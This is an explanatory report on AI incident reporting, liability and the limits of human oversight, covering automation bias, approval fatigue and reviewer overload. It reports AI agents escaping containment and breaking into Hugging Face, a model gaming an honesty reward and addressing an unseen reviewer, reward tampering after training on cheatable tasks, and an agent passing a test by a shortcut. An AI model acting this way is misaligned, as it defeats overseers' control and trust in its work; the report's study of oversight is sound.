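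Reporting also takes time, especially when several authorities require slightly different forms. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. AI companies could face the same problem, with separate deadlines in the EU, California and New York. Both states allow their officials to accept suitable federal rules as a substitute, as the law firm Davis Polk explains for New York, but this will help only once such rules exist.

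Some details are also dangerous to publish. A report on how an agent escaped could help an attacker or a less careful competitor repeat the escape. This risk justifies keeping technical details confidential for a while, but not withholding the whole event from a regulator.

On balance, the evidence supports requiring a short report when a barrier fails in a high-risk test, with a fuller investigation only for serious cases. Less serious near misses could go to a voluntary system that doesn't punish anyone. However, Wei and Heim did not do a full cost-benefit analysis, and they accept that other kinds of governance might achieve more.

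### Candour and liability

If a company writes an honest account of a failure, someone who sues it may use that account as evidence. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery, and a detailed record of what went wrong would help an injured person's lawyer. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, considers this legal risk the main reason companies don't share incidents. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI, and hoped that companies would contribute their own records, but eight years later few have.

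Technology companies face a real risk of lawsuits and investigations. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, so a reporting duty could reduce the evidence that investigators need.

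McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This would help a company improve its own products, but it would not inform other developers or the public. He also advises governments to start with security incidents, because governments have decades of experience collecting them. Such a system could have covered Hugging Face's side of the breach, but it would probably have missed the false police tip, which involved no break-in.

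A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a company from some consequences if it meets certain conditions. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS, proposed one that would shield developers from liability arising from their reports. There is some evidence that such protection encourages individuals to report, though a company with a billion-dollar product may respond differently. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers could not obtain the report.

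Suppose a company discovers a failure, and reporting it would certainly lead to lawsuits from the victims that cost the company $10 million. If the company stays silent, there is a 20% chance that the failure comes out anyway, and the company then pays for the lawsuits plus California's maximum penalty of $1 million. Silence therefore costs an average of 0.2 × $11 million, or $2.2 million. For reporting to be cheaper, a safe harbour would have to remove more than 78% of the company's liability, or the penalty would have to exceed $40 million.

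If auditors and whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to 60%, silence would cost $6.6 million on average, and the safe harbour would need to remove only 34% of the liability. Governments can therefore offer less protection from liability if they are better at finding hidden failures. SB 53 already protects employees responsible for assessing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the authorities. In autumn 2026 California also passed two laws that set standards for independent AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

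This calculation leaves out reputation, which can give companies a reason to disclose. The four companies in TechRadar's count published their accounts without a general safe harbour, although some may have expected a victim or journalist to reveal the events first. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion into its systems when OpenAI published its account.

The Hugging Face case also shows how a badly designed safe harbour could harm victims. Suppose OpenAI had reported its discovery of 27 June, let the tests continue and then broken into Hugging Face. If the safe harbour covered all the facts in the report, Hugging Face could not use the best evidence that OpenAI had known of the danger. A narrower rule could keep the report itself out of court but allow the original logs and messages as evidence. It could also protect only companies that report quickly and fix the fault, and still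 let people they harm claim compensation.

Lawyers might still advise companies not to report under the narrower rule, because regulators could use the report to decide where to investigate. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is therefore sensible. A government could try the protection first on near misses, which leave no victims to compensate, and see whether companies report more of them.

### What public records can prove

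Until such duties cover more events, outsiders have to rely mainly on public records. The AI Incident Database logged 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. Anyone can submit a report, and people review it, according to NIST's presentation *AI Incident Database*. The database had 6,173 reports at the time of the presentation, but several reports can describe the same incident.

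The increase doesn't prove that AI became less safe. If AI use grew by more than 55% from 2024 to 2025, incidents per use fell. The number of failures could also have stayed the same while journalists covered more of them. For example, if the press reported 10% of incidents in the first year and 15.5% in the second, the database would grow by 55%. The AI Incident Monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a similar bias because it collects its cases from the media. Wei and Heim add that independent databases often lack the information needed to explain why an incident happened.

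Counts also depend on how people define a single incident. The TechRadar article that found roughly 30 disclosed accounts put the true number at more than 80, based on its own tally of company reports and other documented cases. Neither figure can be converted to a rate without the number of tests that went well, which is missing for both.

Public records can show that a type of failure is possible, but a lack of reports is only weak evidence that it has not happened. One well-documented breakout can refute the claim that no model would attempt one. In July 2026, KQED noted that Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed no containment failures, but warned that this did not mean they had had none. Both companies later disclosed break-ins by their models.

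Official records have the same weakness when they are secret. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, and the first yearly summary isn't due until 2027. At the August hearing, the legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. It was also hard to tell who had to comply. In January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to have trained a model large enough for the law to apply, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). If the summary lists no incidents, readers won't know whether nothing happened, nothing met the threshold or somebody failed to report.

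## What a human supervisor needs in order to catch errors

Several of the failures described so far got past a person who could have stopped them. Reviewers at Anthropic dismissed correct flags about faulty training tasks, and on-call staff at OpenAI let a test continue on 27 June. Putting a person in the human-supervised control layer is therefore not enough. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a supervisor can reduce risk only if four conditions hold:

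1. Causal power: the supervisor can change what the system does, or what happens as a result.
2. Epistemic access: the supervisor knows enough to recognise the risk and choose a response.
3. Self-control: the supervisor can decide on an action and carry it out, which takes attention and a clear head.
4. Fitting intentions: the supervisor wants to reduce the risk.

Suppose a clerk in a benefits office reviews 100 claims a day, with about four minutes for each. An AI system recommends paying or refusing each claim, and she approves or reverses the recommendation. Late one afternoon, the system recommends refusing a disabled man's claim because it has mistaken a one-off insurance payment of £6,000 for monthly income.

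The clerk's screen has a button for reversing the decision, but if the refusal letter goes out whatever she presses, she has no causal power. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option, and their other examples include a stop button that doesn't work.

A supervisor with a working override button still has to notice the AI system's mistakes. If her screen shows only an applicant's total income and the word "refuse", she can't tell whether the decision is wrong. She needs to see his bank statement, and it would help to know that the system has trouble with one-off payments. She doesn't need to understand everything about the system.

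A supervisor checking her 90th claim of the day may struggle to pay attention when nearly all the others were fine. Sterz and colleagues describe a job watching self-driving vehicles so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. They count this as a loss of self-control, even though the fault lies with the job.

Finally, the office ranks its clerks by how many claims they close, and they must justify a reversal in writing but can approve a decision with one click. A clerk who suspects a mistake may therefore approve the refusal anyway. Having to explain decisions can make people more careful, but Sterz and colleagues warn that requiring explanations only for overrides can discourage people from overriding the system.

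A supervisor needs all four conditions at once. If each held for 90% of claims, independently of the others, all four would hold for only 66%. In practice they aren't independent, since a tired clerk pays less attention and understands less. The framework is a checklist, not an experimental result, and it doesn't specify how much power or knowledge a given job requires.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that it causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as the clerk does if she approves the mistaken refusal. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

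Even diligent people can make these errors. When a system is nearly always right, it is reasonable to focus on other things, and nothing bad happens for a long time. Professional pilots have made both kinds of error in flight simulators. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, they erred about 55% of the time in some scenarios, although they had the information they needed to catch the problem.

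In a more recent study, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates for jobs. Each participant saw a job description and five candidates: two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and one unqualified person included to disguise the study's purpose. Without AI, people chose the racial groups at equal rates. When a racially biased AI made recommendations, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, according to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026). In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson said that people were willing to accept the bias unless it was obvious.

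Experiments like this may exaggerate the problem for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. All four that found no bias used experts doing tasks that resembled their real work, and three others with such experts found only weak bias. A clerk with 100 claims a day has expertise, but like the online workers, she has an incentive to hurry.

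### Human review and discrimination

Policymakers often rely on human review to stop an AI system from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether this works, in a study for the European Commission with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or loan from each of 12 pairs and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. One group had no AI. A second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that took both into account and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

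Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, but with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. They followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, so human review did not remove the discrimination.

Yet they didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, combined with people's own preferences. Such a weak influence would be hard to notice in any single decision, but across hundreds of people it reversed which gender they favoured.

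Real recruitment data look more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. They divided the share of available women whom recruiters or the AI selected by the same share for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment.

| Candidates | Women's selection rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, where recruiters looked at them | 0.710 |
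| Those whom recruiters contacted from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| All those whom the same recruiters contacted, including through their own searches | 0.854 |
| Those whom recruiters contacted for other vacancies, without using the AI's list | 0.813 |

Reviewing the list reduced the gap between men and women, and adding manual searches reduced it further, but neither eliminated it. Recruiters chose which vacancies to consult the AI for, however, so the vacancies in the last row may differ from the rest. The ratio also doesn't account for applicants' qualifications. Kaya works for Jobindex.

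The two studies' results may differ because Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters, while the Commission's participants saw each applicant's gender. Recruiters at Jobindex could also search for candidates the AI had missed. Human review can therefore reduce an AI's bias in some workplaces, but an employer can't assume it will.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask most users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Some users began approving these requests without paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

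Users approved 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. To measure attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving that request did no damage.

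Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused a dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic was about to replace most requests with the automated check, so it had a reason to welcome this result. The testers were also working in an environment that wasn't theirs, and might have been more careful with their own code. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more alert than usual.

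Evidence from real use is consistent with this but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Many users had also given up their power to intervene. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and team subscribers, though it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

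### Overseeing agents in a biology laboratory

Approving actions one at a time is a narrow form of supervision, because steps that are each harmless can together produce a wrong result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study from the research institute Data & Society, examines three broader methods: auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it live and steering it before it starts. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well agents do ordinary research tasks.

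In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged the results across the group. Instead it used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the test. The team found the shortcut only when it audited the agent's steps.

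Audits often fail because there is too much material to review. Passi and Singh describe another study, in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Asking the agent to summarise its own work doesn't solve the problem, because its explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

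Live monitoring could catch a mistake before the agent builds on it, but the supervisor has to understand the work while the agent keeps working. Watching a few revealing signals helps. The lead researcher on the testing project, whom the study calls Ryo, looks at a graph of the movement of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong.

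Some errors leave the graph looking normal. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs, but each label describes the wrong moment. Ryo's team examined runs only afterwards, so this example shows what a live monitor would need to notice, but not how often people notice it.

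Steering means setting an agent's limits and giving it guidance in advance. The scientists disagreed about how much to tell the agent. With short instructions, it had to guess the method and did slightly worse in one small experiment. Detailed instructions cost more to run, and they could give away so much of the solution that the test no longer measured the agent's ability. Similarly, the more mistakes a supervisor outside the laboratory tries to rule out in advance, the more of the work she has to do herself.

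The fieldwork centred on one laboratory, so it can't show how common these failures are. But the scientists were experts whose job was to find the agents' mistakes, and most users have less time and knowledge. Passi and Singh conclude that companies give users pause buttons and approval requests without giving them enough information to use either well.

### Loss of skill

The biologists recognised the shortcut with the flies because they knew how to do the analysis themselves. The World Economic Forum's essay argues that supervisors lose this knowledge when AI does the work they used to practise on. For example, a lawyer who spends two years checking AI-drafted contracts may become worse at noticing a missing clause.

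This is plausible, but the essay offers no new data to support it. It cites Anthropic's research showing that people use AI heavily in skilled work such as software development, but acknowledges that Anthropic declined to predict a general loss of skill.

Some of the evidence may reflect lost attention rather than lost skill. Kaya and Bogers cite research by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had a high-quality AI, apparently because the experienced recruiters had stopped making an effort. Attention can return as soon as the job improves, but a lost skill takes time to rebuild. A new employee who has only checked an AI's work may never have had the skill.

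The essay recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. The benefits office could ask its clerk to decide five claims a day before she sees the system's recommendations. This would take some time, but it would keep her in practice and let the office compare her judgement with the system's.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, this oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article lists five things a supervisor must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Sterz and colleagues compare these abilities with their own conditions.

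| What Article 14 lists | Related condition | What it would mean for the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | Epistemic access | She knows that it confuses one-off payments with income |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Epistemic access and self-control | She remembers that she may be agreeing out of habit |
| Interpret its output correctly | Epistemic access | She knows what its recommendation is based on |
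| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control | She can stop the refusal letter |
| Interrupt the system safely | Causal power and self-control | She can halt all refusals if the error keeps happening |

The list barely covers intentions. An office could satisfy all five points and still reward its clerks for approving as many claims as possible. Sterz and colleagues also note that the list covers a system's output but not its input. In the clerk's case, the mistake is visible only in the input, the man's bank statement. The Commission's experiment also suggests that being aware of automation bias doesn't stop it, since the generic AI influenced participants even after a warning.

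The World Economic Forum's essay argues that a law can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but not that they can tell when they should. This is slightly unfair to the AI Act, because Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But a supervisor who was competent when appointed may not be two years later. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* proposes checking whether oversight works in practice.

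Such checks are harder in some fields than in others. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that it is difficult to prove that an AI has swayed a supervisor when nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been. This is a problem in hiring, for example, because people disagree about what is fair. It is easier to check decisions at the benefits office, where the rules define what counts as income.

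### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, in a 2019 paper that Passi and Singh cite, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person similarly protects the system and the organisations behind it.

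If a disabled man loses his benefits, investigators will find the clerk's name on the approval. They may not find a record that she had four minutes for his claim, couldn't see the bank statement and had already reviewed 89 claims that day. Her managers set the workload and the system's designers chose what she could see, but it will look to investigators as if she made the decision.

Sterz and colleagues consider a person morally responsible only if the first three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control) hold. It would therefore be unfair to blame the clerk if the bank statement was unavailable. If it was one click away and she had time to look, she shares responsibility with the people who designed the job. An investigation should establish what she could have seen and done, as well as what she approved.

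In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. An organisation that gives its supervisors no real choice may therefore weaken their sense of responsibility.

Product design can also shift responsibility to the user. When OpenAI introduced its ChatGPT agent in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would ask permission before taking important actions. Passi and Singh object that this makes the user the safety mechanism. Anthropic's seeded test supports their objection, since most testers approved a dangerous command that they could have refused.

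### What helps supervisors

Human supervision does sometimes work. The Parliament Magazine reports that child welfare experts in the UK corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice, and that people have intervened successfully when their self-driving cars were in danger. Defenders of human oversight argue that better training, better interfaces and fewer decisions would make such successes more common.

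The evidence on training is mixed. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered a system's errors during training later got better at spotting them. But in the experiment behind The Parliament Magazine's article, people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of use. Feedback may also help. Participants in the Commission's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The benefits office could tell the clerk which of her decisions were later overturned on appeal.

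One of the better-supported interface changes is to have people make their own decision before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, though Sterz and colleagues note that people are less willing to accept systems that make them think first. Explanations are less dependable because they can make people trust the AI more even when it is wrong. They help mainly when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. A paragraph on how the system weighs income would probably not help the clerk, but a link to the £6,000 payment in the bank statement would let her see within seconds that it happened only once.

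Some evidence also supports giving people fewer decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its plans, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. They may have had stronger opinions about plans, so this doesn't prove that they caught more errors. Fewer decisions alone also won't solve the problem, because even early in a session Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands.

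Which decisions people are given to check also matters. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases and the kinds of answer the AI tended to grade badly. The study used small workshops to explore people's experiences, so it doesn't show that this approach catches more errors.

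Suppose a clerk checks 100 claims a day, five of which contain an error. If she spends four minutes on each claim and catches 30% of the errors, she finds 1.5 a day on average. If software picks out 20 claims for her to check, she can spend 20 minutes on each and might catch 80% of the errors in them. If those 20 claims include four of the five errors, she finds 3.2 a day. But if the software chooses no better than chance, the 20 claims include only one error on average, and she finds 0.8. At these catch rates, she finds more errors than before only if the software's selection includes more than 37.5% of the day's errors.

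Some systems can make this selection themselves. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the AI produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one answer, the system goes ahead, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, people and AI together were more accurate when the person could choose only from this set. In the benefits office, the clerk would never see the claims for which the set held a single wrong answer, so she would also need to check a random sample of the claims the system decided alone.

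## Can supervision keep up with capability?

A benefits office can choose its clerk's cases well and give her enough time to read them, but she will still fall behind if the AI system handles three times as many claims every year. Several researchers expect this to happen wherever people supervise AI. The argument has four premises:

1. As AI systems become more capable, they do more work, do it faster and take on harder tasks.
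2. The supply of competent human attention grows more slowly.
3. The human-supervised control layer depends on that attention at some step.
4. The average harm from an unreviewed action doesn't shrink fast enough to compensate.

If all four are true, uncaught harm rises unless someone limits the use of AI or changes the layer so that it needs less human attention.

Naito (2026) argues in *The Supervision Paradox* that the law holds people responsible for what AI systems do, but people can check only so much, and economic pressure pushes AI output past that limit. Once it does, people approve work they haven't really checked.

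Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. They think chatbots and image generators spread early because users could check the results in seconds, which isn't true of long or high-stakes tasks. They expect many companies to find it profitable to skip the check. Suppose automating a task earns a company £2 and checking the result costs £5. One unchecked task in 1,000 causes £10,000 of damage, an average of £10 per task, but the company pays only a tenth of that. It makes £1 per task by not checking, while everyone else bears £9 of damage.

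### The workload arithmetic

In the follow-up paper *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) compares the reviewer time available (C) with the time needed, which is the number of items to review (V) multiplied by the time each one takes (L). Reviewers can check everything properly only if V × L ≤ C. Otherwise, they have to skip some items or spend less time on each. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

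Suppose an organisation reviews 10% of its AI system's actions today, the number of actions triples every year, and the number of reviewers grows by 25% a year. Each year, the share reviewed falls to 1.25 ÷ 3, or about 42%, of the previous year's share. If the time each review takes also doubles every year, the share falls to about 21% of the previous year's.

| Share of actions reviewed | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
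|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per review stays the same | 10% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Time per review doubles every year | 10% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

These growth rates are illustrative. If the organisation starts with 1 million actions, it leaves 900,000 unreviewed. Three years later it has 27 million actions and leaves about 26.8 million unreviewed in the first scenario. That is about 30 times as many, even though its reviewers check almost twice as many actions as before.

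Most of that increase comes from the growth in volume. If the organisation had kept reviewing 10% of actions, it would still have 24.3 million unreviewed ones. The drop in the share reviewed matters more when the original 10% were the most dangerous actions, as they should be, because some of those then go unreviewed.

Software development offers some of the best measurements of real growth. On GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, a developer proposes a change in a pull request, which someone can review before merging it into the program. GitHub users merged 538 million pull requests in 2025 and 2.4 times as many, 1.3 billion, in the year to 30 September 2026, according to Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom*. The number of developers grew by about 25%, from over 180 million in the 2025 edition of GitHub's *Octoverse* to over 225 million in the 2026 edition, as reported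 by @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*.

At those growth rates, the share reviewed in the example would fall from 10% to 5.2% in a year. Growth was faster towards the end of the period. Kumari reports in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* that merges in September 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier. At that pace, the share would fall to about 3%. AI agents started more than 40% of pull requests in September, up from 17% in March.

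The comparison is rough because many of GitHub's developers don't review other people's code, and many projects are hobbies that nobody expects to be reviewed. The surge also may not last. But tripling in a year is within the range GitHub has measured.

There is less evidence on how long each review takes. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, their average pull request was 154% larger, and review time rose by 91%. If review time means the time reviewers spent working on each pull request, their total workload would have almost quadrupled (1.98 × 1.91 = 3.8), but it may include time that pull requests spent waiting for a reviewer.

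Reviewers report more strain. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company. Of those who could compare their work with the time before AI-written code, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% found it easier. Reviewers also said, by 47% to 19%, that they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. A newcomer can now use AI to produce in minutes a pull request that takes a reviewer an hour to reject. In another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of respondents considered low-effort AI-written pull requests from newcomers at least a minor issue.

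*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result oversight saturation, and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through. The benefits office, for example, would still have a clerk's name on every decision. Recent evidence also suggests newer models are harder to monitor than older ones.

### Anthropic's training tasks in spring 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic produced training tasks faster than it reviewed them. Anthropic believes faulty tasks, which reward or even require cheating, contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour in its models.

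Anthropic had been building tools to catch cheating since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to cheat it noticed only late in training. It started with a few classifiers and eventually had an automated review of every task before and during training. In February 2026, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Staff discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

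By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than ever, and faster than its systems could vet them. Software could flag a task, but a person had to judge each flag, and faults appeared faster than staff could remove or fix them. Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally trained on models' written reasoning in a fraction of runs. It tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real thinking. Configuration errors in code that had become messy over time caused the mistake.

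In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its active training tasks for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software, required tasks and rewards to follow an agreed specification, and asked the tasks' builders to test and repair them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems including rewards for cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings. Every repaired task had to pass a new certification before returning to training.

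Even so, some faulty tasks escaped detection, and others stayed in use because reviewers dismissed valid flags. Anthropic hasn't said how many flags each reviewer handled, so overload is only one possible reason for the dismissals. Reviewers may also have dismissed valid flags because most flags were wrong, or because they trusted the people who had built the tasks.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating, to see how they would affect its behavior. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Several of Anthropic's public models behaved much better in the same simulations. The experiment used a concentrated set of faulty tasks, so it can't show how much harm a few of them would do among many sound ones. But Anthropic suspects that the faulty tasks it missed in its clean-up contributed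 to the break-ins it disclosed in July, and that the clean-up prevented worse incidents.

This case supports the claim that production can outgrow human review, even at a company that is looking for the problem and has plenty of money. Anthropic responded in both of the ways the argument allows, by limiting the flow of tasks for a month and by changing the review layer so that software could enforce rules that people previously had to check. Anthropic published no figures on tasks or reviewers, so outsiders can't tell whether review has kept up since the freeze. On 31 August, some high-risk training tasks that it had paused after the July incidents were still awaiting manual review.

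### The supply of reviewers

Companies can quickly increase the supply of human attention by reassigning staff, but only until they have no one left to reassign. In the same spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features.

Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, a one-off doubling of capacity delays the overload by 2.6 years. In the example above, where the volume triples and the staff grows by 25%, the workload per reviewer grows by a factor of 2.4 each year. Doubling the number of reviewers would then delay the decline by less than ten months. Slowing the growth of the workload makes a much bigger difference than a one-off increase in capacity.

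Skilled reviewers may also become scarcer. Catalini and colleagues argue that people become experts by doing routine work, so a company that automates its junior jobs will later lack people who can verify the results. The survey by Newman and colleagues offers some support. Developers agreed, by 62% to 19%, that their reviews now felt less like opportunities for mentoring, and one interviewee complained of just passing comments back to a language model. But developers were about evenly divided on whether review had become less useful for understanding their company's code.

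*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that, besides the automation bias described earlier, supervising AI wears down the attention and skill it requires. The paper describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's approval, and tired supervisors tend to approve whatever reads smoothly. Training could then favour work that is easy to approve over work that is right, which would make errors harder to notice.

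Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine's user judges pages, but an agent's user has to authorise actions while keeping track of a long plan. They also expect agents to change faster than people can learn to supervise them. Their evidence of lasting damage is thin, since it includes personal accounts and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. But their argument that agents will outpace supervision doesn't depend on that evidence, because reviewers who keep all their skills can still fall behind if there are too few of them.

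Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. These would probably help reviewers catch more of the errors in what they read, but some of them, such as breaks, also reduce how much reviewers can read.

### AI that screens work for people

People may not need to do most of the checking. In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026), Emre Kazim proposes that AI systems monitor other AI systems continuously, while people set the rules, decide which cases need a human and take responsibility for the outcome. Kazim co-founded Holistic AI, an AI governance company, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. The proposal is still worth taking seriously, because Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while human testers refused under 14%.

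Results from ordinary work are less clear. Among the developers whom Newman and colleagues surveyed, 78% said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet those who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, perhaps because overloaded people are more likely to turn to AI. Most used it to understand a change (79%) or to refine comments (67%), and only 23% let it post comments automatically without editing them, so in most cases it assisted the reviewer's attention without replacing it. Developers gave more praise to measures that moved work back to the author of a change, such as a check before anyone asks a colleague for a review.

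If an AI screen took over 95% of the work in the earlier example, each reviewer could cover 20 times as much, which would delay the decline by about 3.4 years. For reviewers to keep up permanently, the share of work that needs a person would have to fall by 58% every year. One of the weaker parts of Naito's case is that he treats AI assistance as a one-off gain, when a screen can improve whenever models do. Much depends on whether the screen improves as fast as the systems it checks.

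In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied whether supervision can keep up with capability, using games between an overseer and a more capable model that tries to defeat it. They gave each model a rating for each role, as in chess. If the overseer's rating is lower than its opponent's, its chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400)), where the gap is the difference between the two ratings. They also measured how these ratings rise with a model's general ability.

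The four games were Mafia, in which players try to identify a secret killer among them; debate, in which a judge decides which of two AI debaters is right; a search for a hidden flaw in a program; and a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a company. The table shows the overseer's estimated chance of success when it is 400 points weaker in general ability, with the best number of oversight steps.

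| Game | Overseer's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

The debate result is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

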